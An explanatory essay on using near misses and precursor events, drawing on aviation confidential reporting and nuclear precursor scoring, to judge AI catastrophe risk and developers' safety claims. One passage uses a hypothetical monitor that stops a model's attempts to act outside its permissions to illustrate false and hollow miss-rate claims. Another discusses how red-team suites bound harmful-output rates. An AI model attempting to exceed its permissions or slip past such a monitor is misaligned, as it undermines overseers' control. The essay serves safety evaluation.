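# Near misses and precursor events as evidence about AI catastrophe and developers' safety claims

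## Why zero catastrophes is weak evidence of safety

Near-miss and precursor analysis uses events that almost became accidents as evidence about possible future accidents. It matters most in industries where failures are rare but a single one can kill hundreds of people. Aviation bodies collect confidential reports of near misses from the people involved. Nuclear regulators calculate how close each reactor mishap came to core damage, the severe overheating of the fuel.

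Artificial intelligence has the same shortage of accidents. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, meaning death or destruction on the scale of a major disaster. Developers make safety claims, such as that the risk from a system is low or that a safeguard works. Nobody can check these claims by counting catastrophes, because the count is zero for careful and careless developers alike. Events that stopped short of catastrophe are more common and may help show which claims are well founded.

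### The vocabulary, in a kitchen

When a cook heats a pan of oil, the catastrophe would be the house burning down. For that to happen, the cooker's thermostat must fail, the smoke alarm must stay silent, and nobody can be near enough to put a lid on the pan. The thermostat, the alarm and a person nearby are each a *barrier*, a technical or human safeguard that must fail before a catastrophe can happen.

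Suppose the oil catches fire and the cook smothers it. That is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of a safeguard or luck. It is also a *precursor*, an event that completes part of a known path to the catastrophe, which here is the loss of the house. An event is often both, but not always. If the cook finds a flat battery in the smoke alarm, that is a precursor because a safeguard has failed, but few people would call it a near miss. If the fire ruins the kitchen and burns the cook's hand, it is a *lesser incident*, an event that causes real harm but far less than the catastrophe would.

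*Exposure* is the number of occasions when the event could have occurred, here the number of times anyone heats oil. Three pan fires a year would be alarming in a household that fries once a week, but less so in a chip shop. The *conditional probability* is the chance that the house burns down once a pan has caught fire. Most people who put out a pan fire tell no one, so anyone counting these fires also needs the *detection rate*, the share that someone notices and records.

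### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose that every trial carries the same chance p of disaster, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a disaster is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so high that this chance falls below 5%, a clean record is hard to explain, so the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this bound is close to 3/n when n is large.

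Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to use it for procedures in which they had not yet had a disastrous complication. They recommend it for n above 30.

In a hypothetical case, four AI developers each run advanced systems for five years without causing a catastrophe, for a total of 20 developer-years. The shortcut gives an upper bound of 3/20, or 15%; solving the equation exactly, which is better when n is this small, gives 13.9%. The industry's clean record is therefore still consistent with a risk of about 14% a year for each developer. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the four causes a catastrophe in a given year is 45%. Lowering the bound to 1% per developer-year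 would take about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

The 14% is an upper bound, and people who treat it as an estimate err toward overstating the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious upper bound can backfire when used in further predictions or decisions. It recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative", which means stating what else one knows about the event and carrying the whole range of uncertainty forward. Combining several bounds makes the problem worse because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, the pessimism compounds beyond the intended 5%. These points are fair, but people dispute what else is known about AI catastrophe, and the clean record does little to settle that dispute.

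The same arithmetic applies to tests before release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to red-team suites, which are collections of prompts that try to provoke harmful outputs. A model that produces a harmful output once in a thousand prompts has a 73.1% chance of getting through the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT suite without producing one. To cut the chance of such a false pass below 5%, a tester needs about 3,000 prompts, but the largest suite in the comparison has 2,100. A clean run on those 2,100 puts the harm rate below 0.14%. For a service that answers a million comparable prompts a day, that could still mean up to about 1,400 harmful outputs daily.

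A more refined method covers kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), the tester runs the system on randomly drawn inputs and, after each one, updates an upper limit on the chance that the next input will cause a new kind of failure. The tester stops when the limit drops below a threshold set beforehand. This is a better rule than stopping because nothing has gone wrong lately. In its basic form, however, the guarantee assumes that every input is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and an attacker looking for a weak spot does not choose inputs that way.

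### Why more testing does not close the gap

Engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester would have to wait to see one failure in a system that met a typical requirement for aircraft control, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait is about 1.1 million years with a single copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. They note that budgets rarely allow for more than ten copies.

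Repairing faults as they appear does not help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. Extrapolating this trend, they estimated that the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft requirement, and that finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

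Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by asking what a rational observer should believe after a system has run without failure. For an observer with no other information, the chance that a system that has run for a time t₀ without failure will run for a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a failure-free period gives only even odds of another equally long. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first see a billion failure-free hours, or already have very strong beliefs from other sources. In one of their examples, the goal is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, so the observer essentially has to believe before the test begins that the system will reach a million.

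For the 20 developer-years above, this formula gives a chance of 1 in 21, or about 5%, of a catastrophe in the next developer-year. That is lower than the 14% ceiling but still not reassuring. The formula also assumes that the system being observed stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability in one environment does not carry over to another, and that a repair can introduce a new fault of unknown size, so only another long run without failure can restore confidence. AI developers often replace their models and give them new tools and permissions, so years of harmless chatbots are weak evidence about the safety of a system that runs code on its own.

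A developer might argue instead that its process works because every earlier model turned out safe. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n attempts, an observer who began in ignorance should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight safe models in a row thus leave a one-in-ten chance that the ninth is not safe. Littlewood and Strigini consider the assumptions behind this formula optimistic, because a new product is never quite like the old ones.

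There is one real exception, and it might seem to suit AI. Butler and Finelli concede that a tester can establish even extreme reliability for a system that takes inputs rarely in service but quickly on the test bench. A system with one input a day in use and a tenth of a second per test would need only 1.3 years. Developers can run a language model on millions of prompts in parallel, so they can bound the rate of bad single answers quite tightly. The exception gives out when the feared event is a long sequence of actions in the world. Such a sequence is slow to run, hard to stage realistically, and laborious to judge afterwards. (Even for ordinary software, Butler and Finelli observe, deciding whether an output was correct often takes longer than producing it.)

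The usual response is to add more barriers. If three versions of a program vote on every output and each fails once in a million inputs, the vote would fail only about three times in a trillion, provided the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would allow. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are hard to handle, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat another. If joint failures occur once in ten million hours, even a century of testing will probably show none, so it can't rule them out. A developer with three good barriers is therefore justified in multiplying their failure rates together only if it has separate grounds for thinking that the same event would not defeat all three.

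Highly reliable systems can still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention the American Bell telephone switches, which reportedly had no more than three minutes of downtime a year until the large outage of 15 January 1990. People learned how reliable the switches were by using a great many of them for a long time, which would be unacceptable for a system whose failure could be catastrophic.

### Do survivors always see a clean record?

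A more radical argument holds that for the worst events a clean record is no evidence of safety. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) point out that nobody can find their own species' extinction in their past. Their example is a giant volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a million years and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Out of a hundred such histories, 50 have no eruption and people survive in all of them, while 50 have an eruption and people survive in only five. Of the 55 histories with people left to look back, five contain an eruption, or one in eleven. The true chance is one in two, 5.5 times higher. The factor by which the record understates the risk grows without limit as the chance of survival shrinks, and the authors conclude that estimates from history deserve no confidence for events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

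Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives the main reply. He accepts the arithmetic but argues that it answers the wrong question. It describes what survivors should expect to find if they already know the true rate, whereas they need to infer the true rate from what they have found. The long survival of life is itself evidence for a low rate. Once people know that they have survived, the frequency in the record does suggest a higher true rate, as the 5.5 indicates. But the survival had already lowered the estimate, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so a long record is as good a guide to the true rate as a long series of tosses is to a coin's bias.

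The original argument draws much of its appeal from comparisons such as the fishing net. Someone who fishes with a net with six-inch holes and catches only big fish has learned nothing about whether the pond holds small ones. Thomas replies that this is true only because the size of the holes has nothing to do with the pond. If somebody had designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the holes would be evidence that it held no small fish. He also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's past from a planet without eruptions. Her existence never depended on what happened on Earth, so she can interpret the record in the ordinary way. Her counterpart on Earth knows the same facts about volcanoes, and it is hard to see why the two should disagree. The step that Thomas expects others to contest involves a person who does not yet know who they are, in a world where the number of people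 depends on the outcome. Some theories of evidence give that person different odds, but he argues that we should not have to resolve this puzzle before reasoning about chances in the ordinary way.

Thomas seems to have the stronger argument, but the dispute matters less for AI than one might think. Many possible AI catastrophes would kill a great many people but leave survivors to record them, so the anthropic shadow does not apply to them. Ćirković and colleagues write mainly about natural hazards and say that deep history reveals little about most man-made ones. Thomas's conclusion also requires a long record. A thousand tails in a row is good evidence that a coin rarely lands heads, but AI's record is comparable to only a handful of tosses.

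### False, untestable and hollow claims

The absence of catastrophes cannot be used to distinguish accurate safety claims from inaccurate ones. For example, a developer might announce that its monitor stops 999 out of every 1,000 attempts by a model to act outside its permissions, and a record of zero catastrophes would not show whether that figure is right.

The claim is false if the monitor misses one attempt in fifty. A developer can make a false claim honestly, after careful tests that happened to go well. If the developer had said only that its safeguards were "robust", no number of failures would contradict the claim, because it includes no failure rate, conditions or period.

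A claim is hollow when the claimant's evidence and practice do not support it. If a developer tests its monitor 200 times, sees no misses, and publishes a miss rate of one in a thousand, the claim is hollow because 200 clean tests only put the miss rate below about 1.5%, fifteen times the published figure. The claim would also be hollow if the developer ran enough tests but its engineers switched the monitor off whenever it slowed them down. In either case the figure could still turn out to be right. Hollowness depends on what the developer knows and does, so a claim can be hollow for years while the developer has a perfect safety record.

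A developer who honestly claims a miss rate of one in a thousand expects some misses, so the first near miss does not prove that the claim was hollow. At that rate, the chance of at least one miss in 1,000 attempts is 63%, and one should expect about ten in 10,000. How much a single miss counts against the claim depends on the number of attempts. A miss within the first fifty would be some evidence against it, because the chance of that is only 5% at the claimed rate but 64% at a true rate of one in fifty. Thirty misses in 10,000 attempts would be very hard to reconcile with the claim, but they would show only that it was false. It would become hollow if the developer saw the thirty misses and kept publishing the old figure.

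An inspector should also worry about a log with no misses in 10,000 attempts, because the chance of that at the claimed miss rate is about one in 22,000. Either the monitor is much better than its developer says, or nobody recorded the misses.

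## How aviation collects near misses in confidence

An empty log is ambiguous partly because people who see a near miss often have good reasons not to report it. US civil aviation has worked on this problem since the 1970s, when an airliner flew into a mountain that another airline's crew had narrowly missed six weeks earlier.

### The near miss before TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was descending through cloud toward Dulles International Airport, near Washington. When it was 44 miles out, the controller cleared it for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet at once. He noticed that the chart gave 3,400 feet for a nearby part of the route, discussed it with his crew, and decided that the lower figure applied. The aircraft hit the side of Mount Weather, Virginia, about 1,670 feet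 above sea level, killing all 92 people on board.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found that this one had nearly happened before. *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) describes how another airline's crew had misread the same approach in October. They descended to 1,800 feet while still about 25 nautical miles from the Dulles radio beacon, landed normally, and noticed their mistake only when they reviewed the approach afterwards. An aircraft holding exactly 1,800 feet would have cleared the TWA crash site by about 130 feet. The TWA aircraft had sunk below that height, probably because of turbulence and the first officer's handling, so little more than a hundred feet of altitude may have made the difference between a normal landing and a crash.

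The other airline was United, according to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996). In January 1974 it had set up an internal scheme for pilots to report safety problems anonymously, and had promised not to punish anyone for what they reported. The October crew used this scheme. United then asked several of its pilots to read the chart, all of whom read it correctly. It sent its crews a notice reminding them, among other things, that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own.

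United warned its own pilots and also contacted the control tower at Dulles, though the story is often told as if it warned only the pilots. Its representative believed afterwards that controllers would in future give this clearance at about 30 miles and would watch the flights on radar when they had time. But United decided that it didn't need to recommend anything to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that also employs the controllers, and pilots at other airlines heard nothing. The check with the chart was also weak evidence. Even if one pilot in ten would misread the chart, there would be a 59% chance that five in a row would read it correctly, and the pilots in the check were presumably not reading it in cloud and turbulence.

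The FAA already knew about the general problem. In July 1970 TWA itself had written to the agency that pilots and controllers disagreed about what such a clearance allowed, and that this could be disastrous. The FAA sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December and cancelled it the following June. So the lack of a channel between airlines was only part of what went wrong. A national reporting system would have linked the confusion, which the FAA had been hearing about for years, to a particular runway, and could have alerted everyone else who flew there.

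Witnesses at the NTSB's inquiry said such reports seldom reached the FAA or the airlines because pilots and controllers were afraid of punishment. The witnesses asked for a system that gave immunity to the person reporting. The FAA started one in May 1975 and at first took the reports itself. In August the FAA and NASA agreed that NASA would run the system and the FAA would pay for it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

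### One report's path

Suppose a first officer mishears a clearance and descends 700 feet too low before a controller corrects her. Nobody is hurt, but she may have broken a federal regulation. She submits a report form to NASA, online or on paper.

A pilot's report goes to NASA because the FAA could suspend her licence. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from AOPA, the main association of private pilots, quotes the FAA as saying it recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the system. NASA has no power over pilots or airlines, and it has researchers who study human error.

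She gets two kinds of protection, which people often confuse. The first covers the report. In *AC 00-46E*, an earlier circular on the system, the FAA promised not to ask NASA for reports, and NASA promised not to hand them over. A federal regulation also bars the FAA from using a report, or anything it derives from one, to discipline anyone.

The other protection covers the violation itself, if the FAA learns of it from someone else, such as the controller. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* reproduces the terms. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke the rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she filed within ten days of the violation, or of when she became aware of it or should have. The waiver does not cover a deliberate violation, a crime, an accident, or an event that shows she is not competent to fly, and it is not available to a pilot whom the FAA has found in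 violation during the previous five years. Reports of accidents and crimes are not confidential either, and NASA forwards them to the responsible agency with the name attached.

Two analysts, typically retired or experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days. If the controller has filed one too, they combine the reports into a single record. An analyst may then telephone the first officer to ask what she thought she heard, what else she was doing at the time, or why nobody in the cockpit caught the error. This is usually the only chance to ask. NASA cuts off the strip with her name and address and returns it to her as proof that she filed. It then removes identifying details from the record and destroys the original.

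Removing names from a report is easy, but the events it describes can still identify the reporter. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, explain in a review of reporting systems for public transport that this is why removing identifying information requires trained people. For example, an unusual aircraft at a small airport on a known date may be enough to identify the reporter. NASA said in 1996 that it had processed more than 338,000 reports without breaching anyone's confidentiality, and the FAA made a similar statement when the system was 34 years old.

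If the report describes a hazard that someone could remove, NASA sends an alert to whoever has the authority to act, but it cannot order them to do anything. In 2023, after an alert about a confusing stretch of pavement at Los Angeles, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" and move it nearer the runway. Another alert led the FAA to correct two charts that disagreed about which way aircraft should circle while waiting. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts.

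Reports that analysts select for fuller study go into a public, searchable database. NASA also prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter, so pilots at other airlines can read about a hazard before they encounter it. In 1974, pilots at other airlines got no such warning.

Pilots and other aviation workers sent about 400 reports a month in the early days. NASA counted 106,087 in 2023, and intake now generally exceeds 10,000 a month, or about 120,000 a year, according to *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The total since 1976 has passed 2.3 million. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent just over half of the reports, private pilots 16%, flight attendants 15% and controllers 3%.

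### What a hundred thousand reports cannot count

A single report can be enough to show that a hazard exists. If one crew misreads a chart and explains how, other crews could misread it in the same way. The crew's account also shows how the mistake happened, which makes a remedy possible. NASA says the reports played a large part in the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans idle conversation during the busiest parts of a flight.

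Reports can be mistaken, and NASA warns users of its *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify or validate them. This matters less when the hazard is still there, because the recipient of an alert can check the sign or chart in question. When NASA sent an alert about taxi instructions at Charlotte, the airport investigated and concluded that a ramp controller had given a crew the wrong directions.

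The reports are much less useful for estimating how often something happens, because nobody knows what share of cases get reported, and often nobody knows how many times it could have happened. A hundred reports of an error could mean that it happened 200 times and people reported half, or that it happened 2,000 times and people reported one in twenty. The FAA can count take-offs, but nobody counts how often a tired crew receives an ambiguous clearance.

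The share of incidents that people report can change a lot even when flying is no more or less safe. Controllers once sent about 1% of all ASRS reports. In 2008 the FAA started a confidential reporting scheme for controllers, with a box they could tick to send a copy to NASA's ASRS. The National Academies found that the controllers' share then rose to nearly 12%. If everybody else's reports held steady, controllers were sending more than ten times as many reports as before, and the new scheme explains that far better than a tenfold rise in danger.

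Totals for the whole system are just as hard to interpret. Between 2019 and 2020 the number of reports fell by 39%, from 107,879 to 65,656, and NASA (2021) attributed this to the drop in flying during the pandemic. When the total rose again in 2023, AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports, NASA welcomed the rise as a sign of a "healthy safety culture". That may well be right, but more reports would also have arrived if flying had become more dangerous, and we can't distinguish between these explanations from the total alone.

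Pilots' motives for filing also affect which events get reported. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* tells pilots that many people file to obtain the waiver. The database therefore probably overrepresents events where a pilot broke a rule and somebody else might have noticed, relative to dangerous moments in which no rule was broken.

Journalists and local campaigners still want numbers. The Los Angeles Times used ASRS data to report six near midair collisions at Burbank Airport since the start of 2021, according to PRISM's trade newsletter *SafetyWire* (2026). That count is a sensible reason to look closely at Burbank, but it does not show whether Burbank is less safe than an airport with three, because its pilots may report more readily or it may have more traffic.

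Smaller schemes face the same difficulty. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) collects confidential reports from charter and business operators. In the first half of 2025, the monthly number of reports fell from 210 to 146. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) offers seasonal effects, better flying and less reporting as possible explanations. The 2026 edition concludes that the data can direct attention to where risk is concentrated but cannot yet measure how much the risk has changed.

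### Counting the flights on which nothing happened

Calculating a rate also requires counting the uneventful flights, which airlines do through flight-data monitoring. A modern airliner records its speed, height, engine power and many other measurements throughout every flight. The airline copies these recordings and runs software that flags any flight on which a value crossed a set limit, such as the maximum approach speed at 1,000 feet.

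Suppose the software finds 300 such approaches in 100,000 landings, or three per thousand. If 60 of them came from the 4,000 landings at one airport, the rate there is 15 per thousand, five times the average. The airline then knows which airport to investigate, without any pilot having to admit a mistake. Similar software with a map of the terrain would have flagged United's descent in October 1974, even if the crew had never realised their mistake.

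The recordings also have gaps. The software flags only what someone thought to set a limit for, and it reveals little about why a crew acted as they did. A recording of the United flight would have shown the 1,800 feet but not the captain's belief that the controller had allowed it, which the airline could learn only from a candid pilot. Airlines therefore use recordings to measure how often events happen and pilots' reports to understand why.

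The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) also pools data from many airlines, so that analysts can study events too rare to show a pattern in any one airline's data. In 2026 it published a study of the hazards of "circle-to-land" approaches, in which a pilot lines up with one runway and then turns to land on another (PRISM, *SafetyWire*, May 2026).

Automatic records are also better for testing a remedy. The FAA temporarily lowered the traffic pattern at Van Nuys by 200 feet to keep aircraft there away from arrivals at neighbouring Burbank, then checked how often onboard collision warnings had sounded. Early results showed fewer alerts, and the FAA made the change permanent in January 2026. A fall in pilots' reports would have been harder to interpret, because pilots who had heard about the change might have stopped reporting.

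### The survey that NASA withheld

Flight recorders cannot capture everything, and in the late 1990s NASA began work on another way to measure rates, a telephone survey called the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS). Interviewers called a sample of pilots rather than waiting for pilots to come forward. They asked each one how much they had flown recently and how many times they had experienced particular events, such as a bird strike or a near collision.

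Surveying pilots deals with both weaknesses of voluntary reports. The hours flown measure exposure, and the sample includes pilots who have had no incidents to report. If 1,000 pilots flew a total of 100,000 hours and recalled 20 near collisions, the rate is one per 5,000 pilot-hours. By repeating the survey, NASA could in principle have seen whether a new procedure made flying safer. Its contractor interviewed roughly 24,000 airline and private pilots between 2001 and 2004.

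NASA did not publish the results. The Associated Press requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, but NASA refused in 2007, with a senior official writing that their release could damage public confidence in the airlines and hurt the airlines commercially. People familiar with the survey had told the AP that pilots were reporting near collisions and runway incidents at least twice as often as other government monitoring showed. The refusal caused an outcry, and at a congressional hearing NASA's administrator expressed regret about the reason given for it. NASA then released an edited version of the data on the last day of the year.

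In 2009 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, criticised the method. It found that some questions were ambiguous or combined different events, and that some pilots had reported implausibly large numbers of events or flight hours. It advised against using the public data to calculate rates or trends. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, judged the design more favourably but agreed that the sampling made the answers difficult to analyse.

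The leaked claim was hard to assess partly because an airliner has at least two pilots, and both may report the same near collision. This need not distort a rate per pilot-hour, because both pilots' hours count too. But scaling the answers up to a national total without correcting for the double counting would give about twice the true number of events. Whoever produced the "at least twice as often" figure may have made this correction, but outsiders could not check while NASA withheld the data.

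The critics were probably right about the numbers, but NASA was still wrong to withhold them on the grounds that publishing could hurt the airlines' business. That reason would apply most strongly to a survey that was accurate and alarming. Poor questions are a reason to publish the results with warnings, or to improve the survey and run it again.

### Candour or a named airline

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) database can't be used to compare how often different airlines' crews stray from their altitudes, because NASA has removed the details that would identify them. Airlines share their recordings and internal reports on the understanding that nobody will publish a ranking of airlines.

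Even if NASA left the airlines' names in, comparing airlines by their number of reports would be misleading. If one airline had 200 altitude errors a year and its pilots reported half of them, while another had 400 and its pilots reported a tenth, the safer airline would appear in the database 100 times and the more dangerous one 40 times. The safer airline's managers would soon learn to discourage reports, making the next year's comparison worse.

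Airlines run their own reporting schemes under the Aviation Safety Action Program, which began in 1997. A committee with members from the FAA, the airline's management and the union reviews each report, and all three must be able to accept the outcome. The committee rejects reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. A pilot who reports a violation that would not otherwise have come to light receives no penalty. If the FAA has also learned of the violation from another source, the pilot may receive a letter of admonishment.

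All the parties had misgivings. Pilots feared discipline, managers worried about lawsuits and the airline's image, and some people at the FAA disliked what others called a "get out of jail free" card. Yet according to the National Academies, the FAA estimates that 90 to 95% of the reports concern events it would not otherwise have heard about. If fear of exposure stopped those reports, the FAA would learn of only 5 to 10% of the events now reported.

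Airlines have some outside oversight, because an FAA representative sits on each committee. An airline can also check its own safety claims against its recordings. Passengers, journalists, insurers and rival airlines have no such access, so they have to trust that someone inside is looking. NASA admits that nobody can know how many accidents its system has prevented, so the case for the arrangement rests more on examples and good sense than on measurement.

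The bargain is tolerable because it does not extend to accidents. US operators must notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. The NTSB can demand documents and question witnesses, and it publishes its findings with the operator's name. Its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,436 investigative reports and 131 new safety recommendations in a year. Others can then build on the public record. *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National* (Daleo, 2026) describes a further examination by the National Academies of the hazards behind the midair collision near Washington in January 2025.

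Public records of serious events are more complete than voluntary ones, but the numbers are small. The FAA counted nine runway incidents in its two most serious categories in fiscal 2024, and the increase reported in AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* implies 13 the next year. The headline is accurate, but if the amount of flying and the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance alone would put at least 13 of the 22 incidents in the second year about one time in four. It is even harder to tell from counts whether an airline with one serious incident is less safe than a rival with none.

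Investigators can make up for this by studying a single case in depth. In its report on Flight 514, the NTSB named the FAA's failure to act as a contributing factor and said that the agency had known of the confusion for several years. The NTSB could say this because it had the letters, including TWA's from 1970 and the notice that the FAA issued and then cancelled. Anyone who calls a safety claim hollow needs evidence of what the organisation knew and what it did next. ASRS reports, which have the names removed, seldom contain that evidence, and in this case it became public only after 92 people had died. The NTSB's report also describes the October near miss in detail without naming United.

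## How nuclear regulators score an event that stopped short of an accident

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's commercial reactors. Pilots send NASA confidential reports, but nuclear plants are legally required to report certain failures under their own names. In the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, NRC analysts then calculate how likely each of the more serious events was to end in core damage.

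Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, traces the idea to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full calculation of accident risk at commercial nuclear plants. Such a calculation sets out the chains of failures that could lead to core damage and estimates the probability of each. In September 1978 a review committee recommended that the NRC analyse real events the same way as they occurred. The NRC set up a programme to do this in the summer of 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island, in which much of a reactor's fuel melted. The analysts began with a backlog of about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors, which they published in 1982 with an estimate of the whole industry's risk.

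### From a plant's report to a published score

A plant must report any event that departs from the terms of its licence, or in which a safety function fails or deteriorates. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute", because NRC inspectors work permanently at every plant and the penalties for concealment can be severe. Nearly all reportable events should therefore be detected. The NRC also knows how long each reactor has run, so it can calculate the number of events per reactor-year.

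However, a plant can obey the reporting rule and still leave a precursor unreported. Most safety systems have two or more parallel sets of equipment, and plants do not usually have to report the failure of only one set. When the NRC first published its results for 2023, four of the five precursors came from faults for which the plant had issued no event report, and they entered the record through inspection findings.

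The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the next step, screening. Staff at the Idaho National Laboratory, an NRC contractor, check each report against a list of criteria. A report goes forward if, for example, the reactor shut down unexpectedly and something else went wrong too, or if a safety system could not have worked. Reviewers can also send forward any event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage. About 85% of reports meet none of the criteria and drop out.

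An NRC analyst examines the rest and can dismiss many of them after a short calculation or a closer look at the facts. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) includes a case from November 2023, when workers at the Dresden plant in Illinois found air in the pipes of an emergency cooling system. The plant declared the system out of service and fixed the problem in 38 minutes. A contractor later concluded that the system would have worked despite the air, so the event was not a precursor.

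The analyst also checks up to a year of the plant's other reports for faults that overlapped in time. Two minor faults, reported separately, may together have left the plant without a working backup for several days.

The events left after this review get a detailed analysis. The NRC keeps a computer model of each plant. One part, the event tree, starts with a disturbance such as the loss of grid power and branches at each barrier, depending on whether it works or fails. The other part, a set of fault trees, gives the probability of failure at each branch, based on the pumps, valves and power supplies behind it. Early in the programme, analysts had only one standard set of event trees for each of the two main reactor types, so the scores could hardly reflect differences between plants. Starting with the events of 1994, they have used models of individual plants.

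The analyst alters the model to match the event by giving equipment that failed a failure probability of one. Equipment that worked, or that nobody needed, keeps its usual chance of failing, because the score is meant to show how often core damage would follow if the same failures happened again and everything else were left to chance. If the analyst treated every success as certain, every event would score zero, since none of them ended in core damage.

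A second analyst and a manager check the work. Since 2024 the NRC has sent every preliminary precursor analysis to the plant's operator, which has 30 days to comment. Previously it sent only those that scored at least one in 10,000. Operators have access to the model of their own plant, so they can repeat the calculation.

A licensee would naturally prefer a low score, so the NRC asks for documents to support any claim that would lower it. A plant that argues its crew could have used a spare pump, for example, must show that the pump was available at the time, that written procedures covered its use, that the crew had trained with it, and that there would have been enough time to start it. Equipment the plant installed after the event does not count.

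The NRC then publishes the analysis with the plant's name. It also publishes detailed analyses of events it found to be below the threshold, so outsiders can check what it dismissed. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* web page links to a searchable database of every precursor since the programme began. The NRC also publishes annual summaries some months after the end of each year. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out on 16 June 2026.

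Analysts often adopt a rating that NRC inspectors have already made instead of calculating the risk themselves. The inspectors rate the risk from faults that they attribute to a plant's poor performance as green, white, yellow or red. Analysts can use this rating if it covers everything that was wrong at the time and the reactor did not shut down unexpectedly. The official result is then a colour instead of a number. White covers risks from one in a million up to ten in a million, so two white findings can differ almost tenfold.

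### Two measures and their thresholds

The analyst's choice of measure depends on whether the event included an *initiating event*, a disturbance such as an unexpected shutdown or the loss of grid power that could begin an accident. If it did, the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability (CCDP):

CCDP = P(core damage, given the initiating event and the known failures)

Often there is no initiating event. A plant may test a pump, for example, and find that it has been broken for weeks. The analyst then calculates the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) over the time the fault lasted:

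ΔCDP = P(core damage in that time, with the fault) − P(core damage in that time, without it)

The subtraction removes the risk the plant would have faced anyway. If a reactor shut down unexpectedly while equipment was faulty, the analyst calculates both measures and reports the higher one.

A fault is a precursor if it scores at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. The NRC calls it an "important" precursor at 10⁻⁴ and a "significant" one at 10⁻³, and reports significant precursors to Congress.

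The threshold is often higher for initiating events. Reactors shut down unexpectedly from time to time, and each shutdown carries a small risk even when all the safety equipment works. To exclude these routine cases, the NRC calculates the risk of core damage at each plant if it permanently lost its main feedwater, which carries heat away, or its condenser, which turns steam back into water. The plant's threshold for initiating events is the larger of the two results, or 10⁻⁶ if both are lower.

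In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shut down the reactor and cut off part of its outside power. The event scored 6 × 10⁻⁶, below Waterford's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so it did not count as a precursor. In July, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power, and that event counted as a precursor even though it scored lower, at 4 × 10⁻⁶.

### A dead generator, worked through

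A hypothetical plant relies on the grid to power its cooling pumps and has two backup generators. During a test, the crew finds that one generator has been dead for 90 days. The plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year on average. The working generator fails 5% of the time when needed. If both generators are out, the crew has a 10% chance of failing to restore power before the fuel overheats.

With the fault, the probability of core damage over the 90 days is:

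0.03 × (90/365) × 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁵

If the first generator had been in its normal state, it too would have had a 5% chance of failing:

0.03 × (90/365) × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.2 × 10⁻⁵

The increase is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 28,000. That is 35 times the threshold for a precursor but far below the threshold for a significant one.

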